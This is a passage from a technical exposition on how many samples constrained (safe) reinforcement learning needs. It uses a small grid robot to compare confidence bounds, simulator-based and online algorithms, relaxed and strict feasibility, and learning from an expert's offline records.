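At step h, R is at most H − h, the number of steps remaining. On the grid, these ranges sum to 19 + 18 + … + 0 = 190. The bound must cover 2,000 such averages, one for each pair and step, so the log term is ln 80,000, or 11.3. Reducing the total error to 1 then requires about 204,000 visits per pair.

A learner can also bound the transition part for every possible V. Subtracting a constant from V changes nothing, because P̂ and P both sum to 1, so the learner can centre V on the middle of its range. The error at a pair is then at most R/2 times the L1 distance between P̂ and P. Lobel and Parr add this up over an episode. If every reward estimate is within ε_R and every L1 distance within ε_T, the error in a policy's value is at most

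ε_R·H + ε_T·H(H − 1)/4.

The reward error grows in proportion to the horizon H, and the transition error grows roughly with H², which is why *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the reward error "not severe" by comparison. On the grid, the transition error is multiplied by H(H − 1)/4 = 95, and reducing the total error to 1 takes about 450,000 visits to each state-action pair.

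Comparing the two calculations shows what the guarantee for every V costs. Half the range times the L1 width is R·√(ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / 2N), which is Hoeffding's width with 2^S − 2 in place of 2. With 25 states, this roughly doubles the number of visits. On a 100×100 grid where a move might end anywhere, it would multiply them by about 400. If a move can only reach five squares, as on the small grid, 2^S − 2 shrinks to 30 and the guarantee for every V takes about 199,000 visits, no more than the one for a fixed V. (It even needs slightly fewer, because it covers all 20 steps without a separate statement for each.)

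### Value functions that depend on the data

A learner usually chooses its policy after seeing the samples. The policy's value function V then depends on the same next states the learner averages it over, so its values at those states are no longer independent samples of a fixed quantity. Samples that make a risky move look harmless also lead the planner to choose a policy that relies on that move. If the learner only needs to check the policy it chose, it can draw a fresh batch of samples. The policy does not depend on the new samples, so the narrow width applies again.

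In an unconstrained problem, the optimal value function V* is unknown but doesn't depend on the data, and *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) uses a width for (P̂ − P)V* that contains no factor S. Finding a nearly optimal policy is harder because the planner works with an estimate V̂*, which does depend on the data. One way to handle this dependence is the absorbing-MDP argument that Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, adapts from Agarwal and colleagues. For a given state s, it considers a modified model in which the agent stays in s for ever and collects a preset value u. This model doesn't use the samples from s, so its value function doesn't depend on them. If u equals V̂*(s), the modified model has the same value function as the original. The proof therefore takes a union bound over a fine grid of values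 for u, which adds only a logarithm.

With a cost budget, the best policy no longer comes from working backwards through V*, so this argument doesn't apply directly. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues therefore bound the error of all policies at once, and the number of samples they need per pair grows with S. Vaswani and colleagues avoid this factor by solving a series of unconstrained problems, each with a single reward equal to the original reward plus λ times the constraint reward. The learner adjusts λ between problems but rounds it to one of a list of values fixed in advance. The argument for unconstrained problems then applies to each value, and a union bound extends it to all of them at once.

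### How variance saves a factor of H

The figure of 204,000 visits assumes that V could vary over its full range at every step, but no policy can produce that much variation throughout an episode. The total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4. This variance is the sum of contributions from each step, and the transition at step h contributes the expected variance of V_{h+1} at the next state. These expected variances therefore add up to at most H²/4 over an episode, whereas the full-range assumption allows nearly that much at each early step.

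To use this, replace Hoeffding's width by Bernstein's, which for large N is √(2·Var(V)·log term / N). Let σ_h be the standard deviation of V_{h+1} given the state and action at step h. The total error depends on the expected sum of the σ_h, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most √(H × H²/4), or H^1.5/2. The leading term of the total error is then

√(H³ × log term / 2N).

Solving for N gives H³ × log term / (2ε²) visits per pair. On the grid that is about 45,000 instead of 204,000.

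The identity pairs the visits of one model with the values of the other, but the variance argument requires both to come from the same model, so a complete proof has to account for this difference. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues show that the standard deviations in the two models converge, but their bound on the difference shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4), where n is the number of samples per pair. Their result for all policies also requires n to be at least 2592·S²H² times a log term, which is about 12 billion samples per pair with the grid's values. Their H³ therefore describes how the number of samples grows when the accuracy requirement is very strict, and it is little guide to moderate accuracies on a small grid.

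The table shows how many visits to each pair give a total error of 1 on the grid. The row for Bernstein's width contains only the leading term.

| Part of the error | What the guarantee covers | Visits per pair | Simulator calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and costs | All policies | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| Transitions, Bernstein | One policy fixed in advance | 45,000 | 4.5 million |
| Transitions, Hoeffding | One policy fixed in advance | 204,000 | 20 million |
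| Transitions, L1, 5 next states | All policies | 199,000 | 20 million |
| Transitions, L1, 25 next states | All policies | 450,000 | 45 million |

### Why papers often assume that rewards and costs are known

In the worst case, estimating rewards and costs takes about H² visits per state-action pair, and estimating transitions takes about H³. If each simulator call returns a reward, a cost and a next state, the calls used to estimate transitions also provide the estimates of rewards and costs. This is why Vaswani and colleagues claim that learning r and c leaves the leading terms unchanged, and why *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* makes the same assumption.

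In some problems, noise in the observed costs can matter more than noise in the transitions. When moves almost always succeed, V varies little between the next states that actually occur. If a move has a 5% chance of slipping to a square whose expected future cost differs by 0.5 from that of the intended square, V has a standard deviation of 0.11, while the cost of an action in a hazardous square has a standard deviation of 0.5. Most of the noise in a policy's estimated cost on this grid would therefore come from the costs. If a person must judge every cost label, labelling may also take most of the budget, even when there are few labels.

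In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) study agents that train entirely inside a learned model, and derive how to divide a budget between transitions and reward labels. The best split shifts towards labels when labels are cheaper or the horizon is shorter, since a shorter horizon gives errors in the dynamics less time to build up. When they trained neural networks on a synthetic control task with ten times as much data, the mean squared error fell by a factor of about 9 for the reward but only about 1.3 for the dynamics. Visit counts alone would not produce this gap, because in a table the errors in both kinds of estimate shrink as 1/√N. The dynamics network had to predict a whole vector, and Timor and colleagues note that the exact ratio depends on the dimensions and architectures they used.

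### How loose the sums are

Adding up worst cases can produce impossible numbers. After 450 visits to every pair, the L1 width with 25 next states is 0.33, and the linear bound puts the error in a policy's value at about 32 on a scale of 20. It counts the same misplaced probability over and over: once the predicted and the true position of the robot have parted company, a further mistake can't part them again. Lobel and Parr therefore follow the probability that the two still agree, which falls by a factor of at most 1 − ε_T/2 per step. For exact rewards their bound is

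H − (2/ε_T)(1 − (1 − ε_T/2)^H),

or about 14 in this case. They also show that no smaller bound is possible in general. In their example, the agent stays for ever in a state that pays 1, but the model gives it a probability of ε_T/2 of leaving at each step for a state that pays nothing. For small errors the linear and the exact bound nearly agree, so this refinement doesn't reduce the 450,000 visits by much.

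Typical problems are far from this worst case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a decision about when to replace an engine, with four state-action pairs whose transitions the learner must estimate. With 25 samples per pair, the value was off by 0.50 on average, while the linear bound was 14.0. With 5,000 samples, the error was 0.036 and the bound 1.02, so the bound stayed at about 28 times the error. The learner found the optimal policy in every repetition. That is reassuring if the goal is only to find the best policy, but less so for a safe learner, which must also determine whether a policy's cost is below the budget.

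Timor and colleagues tested a related bound, for deterministic dynamics, on 525 combinations of environment, policy and model error. The bound held in all of them, and at the median it was 29 times too large in one family of problems and 286 times too large in the other. But in both families the worst case came within 0.1% of the bound, so a learner that divided its confidence widths by 28 because the bound is usually loose would lose its guarantee.

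### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

Part of the looseness comes from adding widths as if all estimates erred in the same direction. The straight route passes through three hazardous pairs, each once. After 450 visits to each, every cost estimate has a width of 0.10, and the linear sum is 0.30. If the route was chosen in advance, the three errors are independent and some will offset others. Hoeffding's inequality applied directly to the weighted sum of the estimates gives

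√(Σ q(s,a)² × log term / 2N),

which is 0.17 with the same log term. Only one statement has to hold for one route, so the log term can also fall from 8.99 to ln 40, and the width becomes 0.11. The actual standard deviation of the error is 0.04.

The reduction in error disappears when the learner uses the estimates to choose the route, because it then favours routes whose estimates happen to be too low. The linear sum remains valid however the route is chosen.

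Errors don't cancel over repeated visits to the same pair either. If a policy passes through 14 different pairs with equally noisy costs, the standard deviation of its estimated cost is √14, or 3.7, times that of a single pair. If it visits one pair 14 times, the same error counts 14 times, so the standard deviation is 14 times as large. Whether a policy fixed in advance needs H³ visits per pair depends on the same distinction. To first order, the variance of its value error due to transitions is Σ q²σ²/N, where σ is now the standard deviation of V at the next state for that pair. If the policy visits H different pairs once each, the variances σ² add up to at most H²/4, so the standard deviation of the error is at most H/(2√N). If it visits a single pair H times, σ² is at most H/4, but q² is H², so the standard deviation can reach H^1.5/(2√N). The first case needs on the order of H² visits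 per pair, and the second needs on the order of H³.

Liu attributes the H³ factor in the general sample-size bounds to such repeated visits and tests this explanation in a small example. The setting adds a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which makes the loss from small errors proportional to 1/N. Each of two actions leads to its own state, which gives a reward of 1 at every step until the process leaves it. The two states differ only in the probability of staying, and the learner must find out which action leads to the longer stay. The constant in front of 1/N grew with the horizon as H^3.07. When Liu replaced each stay with a chain of separate states with the same probabilities, so that the process never returned to a state, the constant grew only as H^2.06.

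### Where to spend the samples

So far every pair has received the same number of samples, but a simulator lets the learner choose. Suppose that it wants the narrowest possible guarantee for the cost of one policy with known occupancies, and that its budget is n samples in total. It has to minimise

Σ q_i·√(log term / 2n_i) subject to Σ n_i = n.

At the best split, moving one sample from one pair to another must not help, so an extra sample has to reduce the sum equally at every pair. The reduction is proportional to q_i / n_i^(3/2). Setting it equal across pairs makes n_i^(3/2) proportional to q_i, and therefore

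n_i ∝ q_i^(2/3).

The number of samples for a pair should grow as the 2/3 power of how often the policy visits it, so a pair visited eight times as often should get four times as many samples. The exponent is below 1 because each extra sample helps less when a pair already has many.

For two pairs with occupancies 0.9 and 0.1 and a budget of 1,000 samples, the best split is about 812 to 188, in proportion to the two-thirds powers of the occupancies, 0.932 and 0.215. With two means and a failure probability of 0.05, the log term is ln 80. An equal split then gives a summed error of 0.066, and the best split gives 0.0575, about 13% less. Splitting in proportion to occupancy, 900 to 100, gives 0.059, only 3% more than the best split, and is roughly the split the learner would get by running the policy. Giving all 1,000 samples to the first pair would be much worse, because the second pair could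 then have any cost between 0 and 1, which alone could contribute an error of 0.1.

Minimizing the expected squared error of the policy's estimated cost leads to a different exponent. This error is Σ q_i²σ_i²/n_i, where σ_i is the standard deviation of a single sample, and it is smallest when n_i is proportional to q_i·σ_i. For two equally noisy pairs with occupancies 0.9 and 0.1, this rule splits 1,000 samples into 900 and 100 and lowers the root mean squared error by 22% compared with an equal split. When the weights q_i are equal, the rule is called Neyman allocation. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (Lin, Ham and Bojinov, 2026) finds that when the σ_i are unknown but differ enough, a learner can beat an equal split at modest sample sizes by estimating them in a short pilot phase.

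For a policy with several steps, the rule must also account for later steps. Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, use sampling proportions that depend on the policy's probability of each action, the noise in its reward and the uncertainty in the states to which it leads. An action with a perfectly predictable reward can therefore still need many samples if it leads to states with noisy rewards. Liu gives the corresponding rule for finding a good policy under the penalty described above, and shows that equal sampling can need up to K times as many samples as the best allocation, where K is the number of state-action pairs. Equal sampling is least efficient when a few noisy transitions on the optimal policy's route have most of the influence.

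On the grid, the detour visits six pairs once each and stays on the goal for 14 steps. If the transitions are known and the learner divides its samples by the 2/3 rule, about 7,400 simulator calls guarantee a total error of at most 1 for this policy, compared with 180,000 when it samples all 100 pairs equally. But none of the 7,400 calls are in the hazardous squares, so the learner can't tell from them whether the straight route would stay within the cost limit.

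## How many simulator calls are enough for a safe policy?

The 7,400 calls in the last calculation are enough only for a policy that the learner has already chosen. To choose one, the learner needs samples of every pair that a good policy might use. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues give an algorithm for this, Optimistic-GMBL ("generative model based learning"), and prove how many calls are enough.

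### Searching over models as well as policies

Optimistic-GMBL calls the simulator n times for every state-action pair to compute estimates P̂ of the transition probabilities. It takes the rewards and costs as known. It then builds a confidence set of every model whose transition probabilities all lie within a confidence width β of P̂. This width is at most √(ln(4/δ_P) / 2n), which is 0.097 on the grid with n = 1,000. Finally, the algorithm looks for the policy and the model from this set that together give the highest expected reward with an expected cost within the budget.

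Searching over both at once seems to rule out linear programming, because the probability of a particular move is a product of two unknowns, the occupancy of a pair and its transition probability. The algorithm therefore uses the product itself as the variable. Let q(s,a,s′,h) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step h, takes action a and moves to s′. Summing over s′ gives the occupancy of the pair at that step, and membership of the confidence set becomes the condition

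(P̂ − β)·Σ_y q(s,a,y,h) ≤ q(s,a,s′,h) ≤ (P̂ + β)·Σ_y q(s,a,y,h).

This is linear in q, and so are the reward, the cost and the balance between arrivals and departures in each state. An ordinary solver can therefore find the optimum of this extended linear program, although it has 50,000 variables on the grid instead of 2,000. The solution may give the same pair different transition probabilities at different steps, even though the grid's rules never change. This enlarges the set of models, but the set still contains the true one.

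A learner with a simulator and no cost budget can plan in the empirical model alone, because every model has a best policy. With a budget, there may be no policy that meets it in the empirical model, even if one does in the true model. Suppose that the robot has only one possible first move, that this move slips with probability 0.05 onto a square with a cost of 1, and that nothing else costs anything. Every policy then has an expected cost of 0.05, which just meets a budget of 0.05. But in 100 samples of the move, there is a 38% chance of six or more slips, in which case every policy exceeds the budget in the empirical model and the linear program has no solution. With 10,000 samples, the chance of having no solution is 49%, so more samples don't help when even the safest policy uses the whole budget. A confidence set helps because, with high probability, it contains the true model, where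 some policy meets the budget.

Whenever the set contains the true model, the best policy paired with that model is one of the candidates in the search. The winning candidate must therefore have a predicted reward at least as high as the true optimum, and its predicted cost is at most b. Its true reward and cost can fall short of the prediction only by the difference between two models in the set, which HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues bound for all policies at once. They conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward is within ε of the best and the cost is at most b + ε if the total number of calls is at least

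256·S²A·H³·ln(12(m + 2)SAH/δ) / ε²,

where m is the number of cost constraints. The second factor of S comes from covering every policy. The theorem applies only when ε is below (2/9)√(H/S), which is about 0.2 on the grid. For ε = 0.1, a tenth of the cost budget, it gives 7.3 trillion calls.

That number is larger than necessary because the proof counts how much the difference between the models affects the reward twice, once for the best policy and once for the chosen one. The proof doesn't need to count it for the best policy, since the predicted reward is already at least as high as the true optimum. Leaving it out would reduce the number of calls to a quarter.

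### A hundred constraints instead of one

The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm. Going from 1 constraint to 100 raises m + 2 from 3 to 102, which adds ln 34, or about 3.5, to a log term of 14.2 on the grid, so the learner needs 25% more calls. Each sampled next state is equally useful for predicting every cost, so extra constraints only add statements that must hold at the same time, which the union bound covers. Vaswani and colleagues likewise expect a factor of only log(m + 1) when the learner must also estimate the rewards and the m costs.

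The number of simulator calls grows with the logarithm of m, the number of costs. But if a person has to judge each cost separately, 100 costs require 100 labels per call, and the labelling per call grows in proportion to m.

### The same method without a simulator

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues also give a version, Online-CRL, for an agent that can only act in its environment. At the start of each episode, the agent updates P̂ and the widths from its visit counts, solves the extended linear program, and follows the resulting policy until the episode ends. If the optimistic model makes a route look better than it is, the agent takes that route, the widths along it shrink, and the overestimate disappears.

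Up to log terms, the policy misses the target accuracy ε on reward or cost in at most S²AH²/ε² episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. An episode has H steps, so this is at most S²AH³/ε² steps, the same growth as with the simulator. The growth is the same even though the agent can't visit pairs at will, because a pair that its policy rarely reaches has little influence on the policy's value. The proof leaves out pairs with an occupancy below ε/(4HS), which is 0.00005 on the grid for ε = 0.1. The theorem doesn't limit how far the policy may exceed the budget in the episodes that miss the target, which matters for safety during learning.

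HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues compared the two algorithms on three small grid problems. Two of them limited the number of moves to the right, on a 3×3 and a 5×5 grid. The third, on another 3×3 grid, gave one bad state a cost and set the budget to zero. Averaged over 25 runs, both algorithms reached the optimal reward in all three problems, but Online-CRL was consistently better on both reward and constraint violation, with fewer samples. They explain that Online-CRL samples the important pairs often, whereas equal sampling uses most of its calls on pairs that no good policy uses. Tiny grids also suit the online agent, because every important pair is only a few moves away. The simulator would have more of an advantage if the path to an important pair were long and unlikely.

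### When a small excess is acceptable

Optimistic-GMBL meets the standard that Vaswani and colleagues call relaxed feasibility: the reward is within ε of the best, and the cost may exceed the budget by up to ε. Their own algorithm meets it by planning in the empirical model instead of searching over models. It loosens the budget by 3ε/8 so that the best policy still fits if its estimated cost is too high by up to that amount.

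Their learner solves a series of unconstrained problems in which λ is the penalty per unit of cost. λ goes up if the best policy for its current value exceeds the budget and goes down if that policy stays below it. The final policy is to pick one of the policies from all these rounds at random and follow it. Before planning, the algorithm also adds a tiny random amount to every reward. This makes the best action in each state better than the runner-up by a definite margin, so slightly different models lead to the same policy and the union bound has fewer candidates to cover.

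Up to constants and log terms, the number of calls is

SAH³/ε²,

where H stands for 1/(1−γ) because their problem is discounted. Previous work had already shown that no algorithm can do better than this rate in unconstrained problems. A budget that the learner may exceed slightly therefore doesn't make the problem grow any faster. The rounds of planning reuse the same samples, but there can be very many of them: with an effective horizon of 20 and ε = 1, the settings in the proof allow up to about 840 million.

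The bound of Vaswani and colleagues lacks a factor of S, which is a clear gain for large problems but not on the grid. With the constants from the proof, an effective horizon of 20 and ε = 0.1, their bound on the grid is 27 trillion calls, compared with 7.3 trillion for Optimistic-GMBL. It becomes the smaller bound only at around 100 states.

For a problem this small, the L1 widths from the previous section give a much better guarantee than either theorem. Suppose the estimated reward and cost of every policy are within w of the true values, and the learner plans in the empirical model with the budget b + w. The best policy fits this budget, so the learner finds a policy whose estimated reward is at least as high. Its true reward is then within 2w of the best, and its true cost is at most b + 2w, so w = ε/2 is enough for relaxed feasibility. When a move has five possible outcomes, w = 1 requires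 199,000 visits per pair, and the number grows as 1/w². For ε = 0.1, that is about 80 million visits per pair, or 8 billion calls, roughly a thousandth of 7.3 trillion. This requirement grows as H⁴ instead of H³, so the theorems give the better guarantee when the horizon is long enough.

For ε = 1, the same calculation gives only 80 million calls, but the robot's expected cost could then be as high as 2, twice its budget. Vaswani and colleagues note that the tolerances for reward and cost can differ.

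### The price of staying within the budget

Strict feasibility requires the expected cost to be at most b, though this guarantee can still fail with probability δ. The learner has to leave a safety margin, and the question is how much reward it loses by doing so.

Let the slack ζ be the distance between the budget and the expected cost of the safest policy. Suppose first that the learner knows the model and lowers its budget from b to b − Δ. It can follow the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise. This reduces the expected cost by at least ζ × Δ/ζ = Δ. It gives up at most the whole reward of an episode, H, with probability Δ/ζ, so the loss is at most

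HΔ/ζ.

With estimated costs the mixture has to be a little more cautious. If every estimate is within w, planning with a budget of b − w ensures that the true cost is at most b. But the estimated cost of the mixture may also be too high by w, so its true cost must be as low as b − 2w for it to fit. This takes a share of 2w/ζ for the safest policy and costs up to 2wH/ζ of reward. Errors in the estimated rewards add another 2w, as in the relaxed case, and the total loss is at most

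2w(1 + H/ζ).

To keep this below ε, the learner needs estimates 1 + H/ζ times as accurate as relaxed feasibility requires. The number of visits grows with the square of that factor, or roughly as (H/ζ)² when the slack ζ is small compared with the horizon H. On the grid, the detour uses none of the budget of 1, so ζ = 1 and the visits rise 441-fold. With a slack of 2, they would rise 121-fold.

Most problems are more favourable than this bound assumes. On the grid, lowering the budget by Δ shifts a probability of 2Δ/3 from the straight route to the detour. This reduces the reward by 4Δ/3, whereas the formula HΔ/ζ allows for a loss of 20Δ. The reward lost per unit of budget, here 4/3, is the Lagrange multiplier λ* of the constraint. Vaswani and colleagues also derive their loss from this multiplier, and use the slack only to bound it from above. With the true value of λ*, the strict guarantee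 takes about 5 times as many visits as the relaxed one.

| Guarantee on the grid | Accuracy w for every policy | Visits per pair | Simulator calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward within 1 of the best, cost at most 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 million | 80 million |
| Reward within 0.1 of the best, cost at most 1.1 | 0.05 | 80 million | 8 billion |
| Reward within 1 of the best, cost at most 1, worst-case rate of 20 | 0.024 | 350 million | 35 billion |
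| Reward within 1 of the best, cost at most 1, true rate of 4/3 | 0.21 | 4.3 million | 430 million |

The learner doesn't know the true rate in advance, but it can find out while sampling. At any point, it can use its data to compute an upper bound on the reward of any policy within the budget and a lower bound on the reward of its own cautious policy. It can stop once these bounds differ by less than ε, provided that its confidence widths hold for all visit counts at once.

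The strict bound of Vaswani and colleagues follows the same logic. Replacing ε by an accuracy of εζ/H in their relaxed bound turns SAH³/ε² into

SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

The algorithm needs the slack ζ as an input, but it can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 with about SAH³/ζ² additional calls. This adds little to the total, since the main bound is larger by a factor of H²/ε². The constants in the proof are large, however. For a reward within 1 of the best and ζ = 1, the proof reserves a margin of only 0.00125 and uses about 3 quadrillion visits per pair, compared with 350 million in the table. The formula shows how the number of calls scales with S, H and ζ, but it isn't a practical guide to how many to make.

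If the slack ζ is a fixed fraction of the horizon H, then H/ζ is a constant, and strict feasibility takes at most a constant factor more simulator calls than relaxed feasibility. Tight budgets require more calls because they make ζ small, and halving ζ roughly quadruples the number of calls. Adding constraints can also increase the number of calls by more than the logarithmic factor, because ζ is the margin that a single policy can keep on all constraints at once, and each new constraint can reduce it.

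### Why the price is unavoidable in the worst case

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions. The first earns a reward of H but exceeds the cost budget by ζ, and the second earns nothing and stays below the budget by ζ. The best policy chooses each half of the time and earns H/2. Take H = 20 and ζ = 1, and suppose the learner's only error is to overestimate the second action's cost by 0.1. To stay within the budget by its own estimates, it must choose the second action with probability 1/1.9, or 52.6%. It then earns 9.47 instead of 10, so an error of 0.1 in cost loses 0.53 in reward. If it instead underestimates the cost by 0.1, it chooses the second action too rarely and exceeds the budget by 0.048.

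For a small error e, the loss is about He/(4ζ). To keep the loss below ε, e must be at most 4εζ/H, which matches the upper bound up to a constant factor.

To show that every algorithm needs this many samples, Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of CMDPs with SA uncertain pairs. At each of these pairs, the agent remains in the same state with some probability and keeps collecting reward until it leaves. In one CMDP, a reference state is the best place to stay. In each of the others, one of the SA pairs is better than the reference by a value of order εζ/H. A learner interested only in reward could ignore this difference, but the constraint multiplies its effect by H/ζ, so the learner has to find out whether a better pair exists and which one it is. Detecting a difference of size Δ between pairs takes on the order of H³/Δ² samples, and the learner must check all SA pairs. With Δ = εζ/H,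 this comes to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), the same as the upper bound.

The lower bound holds for small ε and for discount factors close to 1. It describes the hardest problems of a given size, so the grid can need far fewer calls without contradicting it. No algorithm can guarantee fewer calls than the bound for every CMDP with a given slack, but one that adapts to the true rate of exchange can need far fewer on most of them.

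### Large state spaces and endless tasks

Bounds proportional to SA are of little use when there are millions of states. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* replaces the table with features, a known list of d numbers for each state-action pair, and assumes that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. The learner samples only a core set of roughly d pairs, chosen so that their features represent those of all other pairs. A pair with a visit count of zero can therefore have a narrow confidence width, which is impossible in a table without further assumptions.

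Up to log terms, this takes d²H⁴/ε² calls for relaxed feasibility and d²H⁶/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, where d is now the number of features, not constraints. Ignoring constants, the relaxed bound is lower than the one for tables only if d²H is smaller than SA. That limits the grid to two features, and a problem with a million state-action pairs and a horizon of 20 to about 220.

Moving from relaxed to strict feasibility again multiplies the number of calls by (H/ζ)², and the proof shows that this increase has little to do with features. Suppose a learner can use any method to solve unconstrained problems and evaluate policies, as long as both are accurate to within f. For relaxed feasibility, the final policy loses at most 4f of reward and exceeds the budget by at most 6f. For strict feasibility, it can lose 16f·H/ζ of reward. In the tabular setting, this general method needs as many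 calls as the algorithm of Vaswani and colleagues, up to log terms.

Some tasks have no end and no natural discount. For example, a robot that runs continuously may have to keep its average cost per step below a limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces the horizon with two quantities. The transient time is the expected number of steps before a policy reaches the states it will keep visiting forever. The bias span measures how much the starting state affects the total reward or cost beyond the long-run average. With D as their sum, the paper's algorithm takes SA·D/ε² calls for relaxed feasibility and SA·D/(ε²ζ²) calls for strict feasibility, up to log terms.

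Strictness increases the number of simulator calls by a factor of 1/ζ² here, where ζ is the slack per step. This matches the factor of (H/ζ)² when ζ is the slack over a whole episode of H steps. For example, a slack of 1 over an episode of 20 steps is 0.05 per step, and 1/0.05² is 400, the same as (20/1)².

These bounds require more conditions than the earlier ones. The learner must know upper limits on the transient time and the bias span, and the proof assumes a limit on how much the value of any policy can vary over time. Wei and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs the part of the strict bound that comes from the bias span. They prove the same for the part that comes from the transient time, but only for algorithms that sample all pairs equally, so a learner that directs its calls to the right pairs might do better.

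An unlucky random draw also matters more when the task never ends. Their algorithm returns a policy that draws one deterministic policy at the start and follows it for ever. The average over possible draws meets the budget, but one of the policies may exceed it, and an agent that draws that policy will exceed the budget permanently. On the grid, the robot draws again at the start of the next episode, so an unlucky draw lasts only 20 steps. A machine that runs without resets never draws again, so meeting the budget on average is a poor safety guarantee for it.

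Liu, Li and Yang showed in 2026 that in episodic tasks, even under strict feasibility, the number of samples an agent needs can grow at the same rate online as with a simulator. However, every hazardous sample the agent takes online has real consequences.

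## How much of the model do an expert's own visits determine?

A learner with a fixed set of an expert's episodes can't choose its visit counts, as it could with a simulator, because the expert's behavior has already determined them. With n episodes, the expected count of a state-action pair (s,a) is n·q(s,a), where q is the expert's occupancy. The episodes here include the reward and cost of every step.

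One example is a cautious expert on the grid who goes straight through the hazardous squares in one episode out of ten and otherwise takes the detour. Rare slips also lead to other squares, where the expert takes a particular action 0.02 times per episode.

| Pairs | Visits per episode | Count after 1,000 episodes | Width of the cost | Episodes for 450 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on the goal | 14.2 | 14,200 | 0.018 | 32 |
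| Each move of the detour | 0.9 | 900 | 0.071 | 500 |
| Each move of the straight route | 0.1 | 100 | 0.21 | 4,500 |
| A pair reached by a slip | 0.02 | 20 | 0.47 | 22,500 |
| A pair the expert never uses | 0 | 0 | no information | never |

These are the widths for a visit count fixed in advance. They are valid for the costs here because the expert's route doesn't depend on which costs occur. The 22,500 episodes in the fourth row take 450,000 steps to produce 450 samples, which a simulator would supply in 450 calls.

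For judging the expert's own policy, the wide intervals do little harm, because the policy rarely uses the pairs that have them. If the transitions are known, the error in the policy's cost is at most the sum of q × √(log term / 2nq), or √(q × log term / 2n), over the K pairs that the expert uses. The occupancies add up to H, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this sum is at most

√(K × H × log term / 2n).

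The cautious expert uses 11 pairs, leaving slips aside, and about 990 episodes are enough for an error of 1.

### Learning a better policy from the expert's records

The learner usually wants a different policy. Let q* be the occupancy of this target policy, and let C be the largest value of q*/q over all pairs that the target policy uses. C is the coverage coefficient. If the expert visits a pair at least 1/C times as often as the target policy does, the same calculation gives an error of at most

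√(C × K × H × log term / 2n),

so the number of episodes grows in proportion to C. The best policy on the grid goes straight with probability 2/3, compared with the cautious expert's 0.1, so C is 6.7 and the guarantee takes about 6,600 episodes instead of 990. After 1,000 episodes, the hazardous squares contribute 0.06 to the uncertainty about the expert's cost but 0.42 to the uncertainty about the target policy's. If the expert never went straight, C would be infinite and no number of episodes would be enough.

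Chen and Zhang prove that a learner with unknown transitions also needs a number of records proportional to C. Their records are independent transitions drawn from a fixed distribution, and C compares the target policy's share of visits to each pair with that pair's share of the records. In the notation used here, the lower bound is of the order of

min{SA, S + m} × C × H³/ε²,

where m is the number of constraints. An algorithm with fewer records must, on some CMDP, either lose more than about ε of reward or break the constraints by a substantial amount.

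The simulator bounds depended only logarithmically on the number of constraints, m, but here m is added to S. This is because the linear program over occupancies always has an optimal solution with at most S + m non-zero entries. The best policy therefore needs roughly one action per state, plus one more for each constraint. On the grid, the best policy uses 11 state-action pairs in 10 squares, because it randomizes only at the start. For the lower bound, Chen and Zhang construct a problem whose constraints cap the probability of each action, so the best policy has to spread over many actions. The learner must then find out which of these actions are worth taking from little data on each.

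Their algorithm, deviation-controlled primal-dual learning (DPDL), first counts how often each pair appears in a batch of records. As it goes through further records, it adjusts a candidate occupancy together with penalties for breaking the cost limits or the balance of arrivals and departures. It weights each record by the candidate policy's share of visits to that record's pair, divided by the pair's share of the data. A rarely recorded pair could get so large a weight that a single lucky record would change the result, so DPDL caps these ratios and searches only among policies that stay below the cap. It also tightens the constraints slightly so that, with high probability, the final policy satisfies all the original constraints.

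If the cap is at least C and of the same order, the algorithm needs about (S + m)·C·H⁴/(φ²ε²) records, where φ is the slack divided by the horizon, ζ/H. Chen and Zhang describe this as optimal up to a factor of H, which is true if φ is a constant. For a fixed slack ζ and a long horizon, the gap between the upper and lower bounds also includes (H/ζ)², the factor that strict feasibility adds with a simulator. Chen and Zhang prove that some slack is necessary to avoid violations altogether, but their offline lower bound doesn't establish how the number of records must grow as the slack shrinks.

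The learner can't calculate C beforehand, because it depends on the unknown best policy. An adaptive version of DPDL starts with a low cap and doubles it until the resulting policy passes a safety check and another doubling no longer raises the reward noticeably. With high probability, the final cap is at most 4C. Records from one long run are not independent, so the bound for them grows by the square of the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state continues to affect the process.

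### Keeping the expert's habits where counts are low

A learner that knows the expert's policy can limit its changes to places where the data support them. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) present SPIBB, a method that aims for a new policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, earns at most ε less than the baseline, the policy that collected the data.

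Planning in the empirical model achieves this if every pair has enough visits. With L1 widths of w, the error in comparing two policies is at most 2H·V_max·w, where V_max bounds the absolute value of the expected total reward. Setting this equal to ε gives

N ≥ 8H²V_max² × ln(2SA·2^S/δ) / ε².

On the grid, subtracting 1/2 from every reward makes V_max equal to 10, and ε = 1 then requires 8.2 million visits to every state-action pair. An expert's data will never meet this condition, because the expert never visits some pairs.

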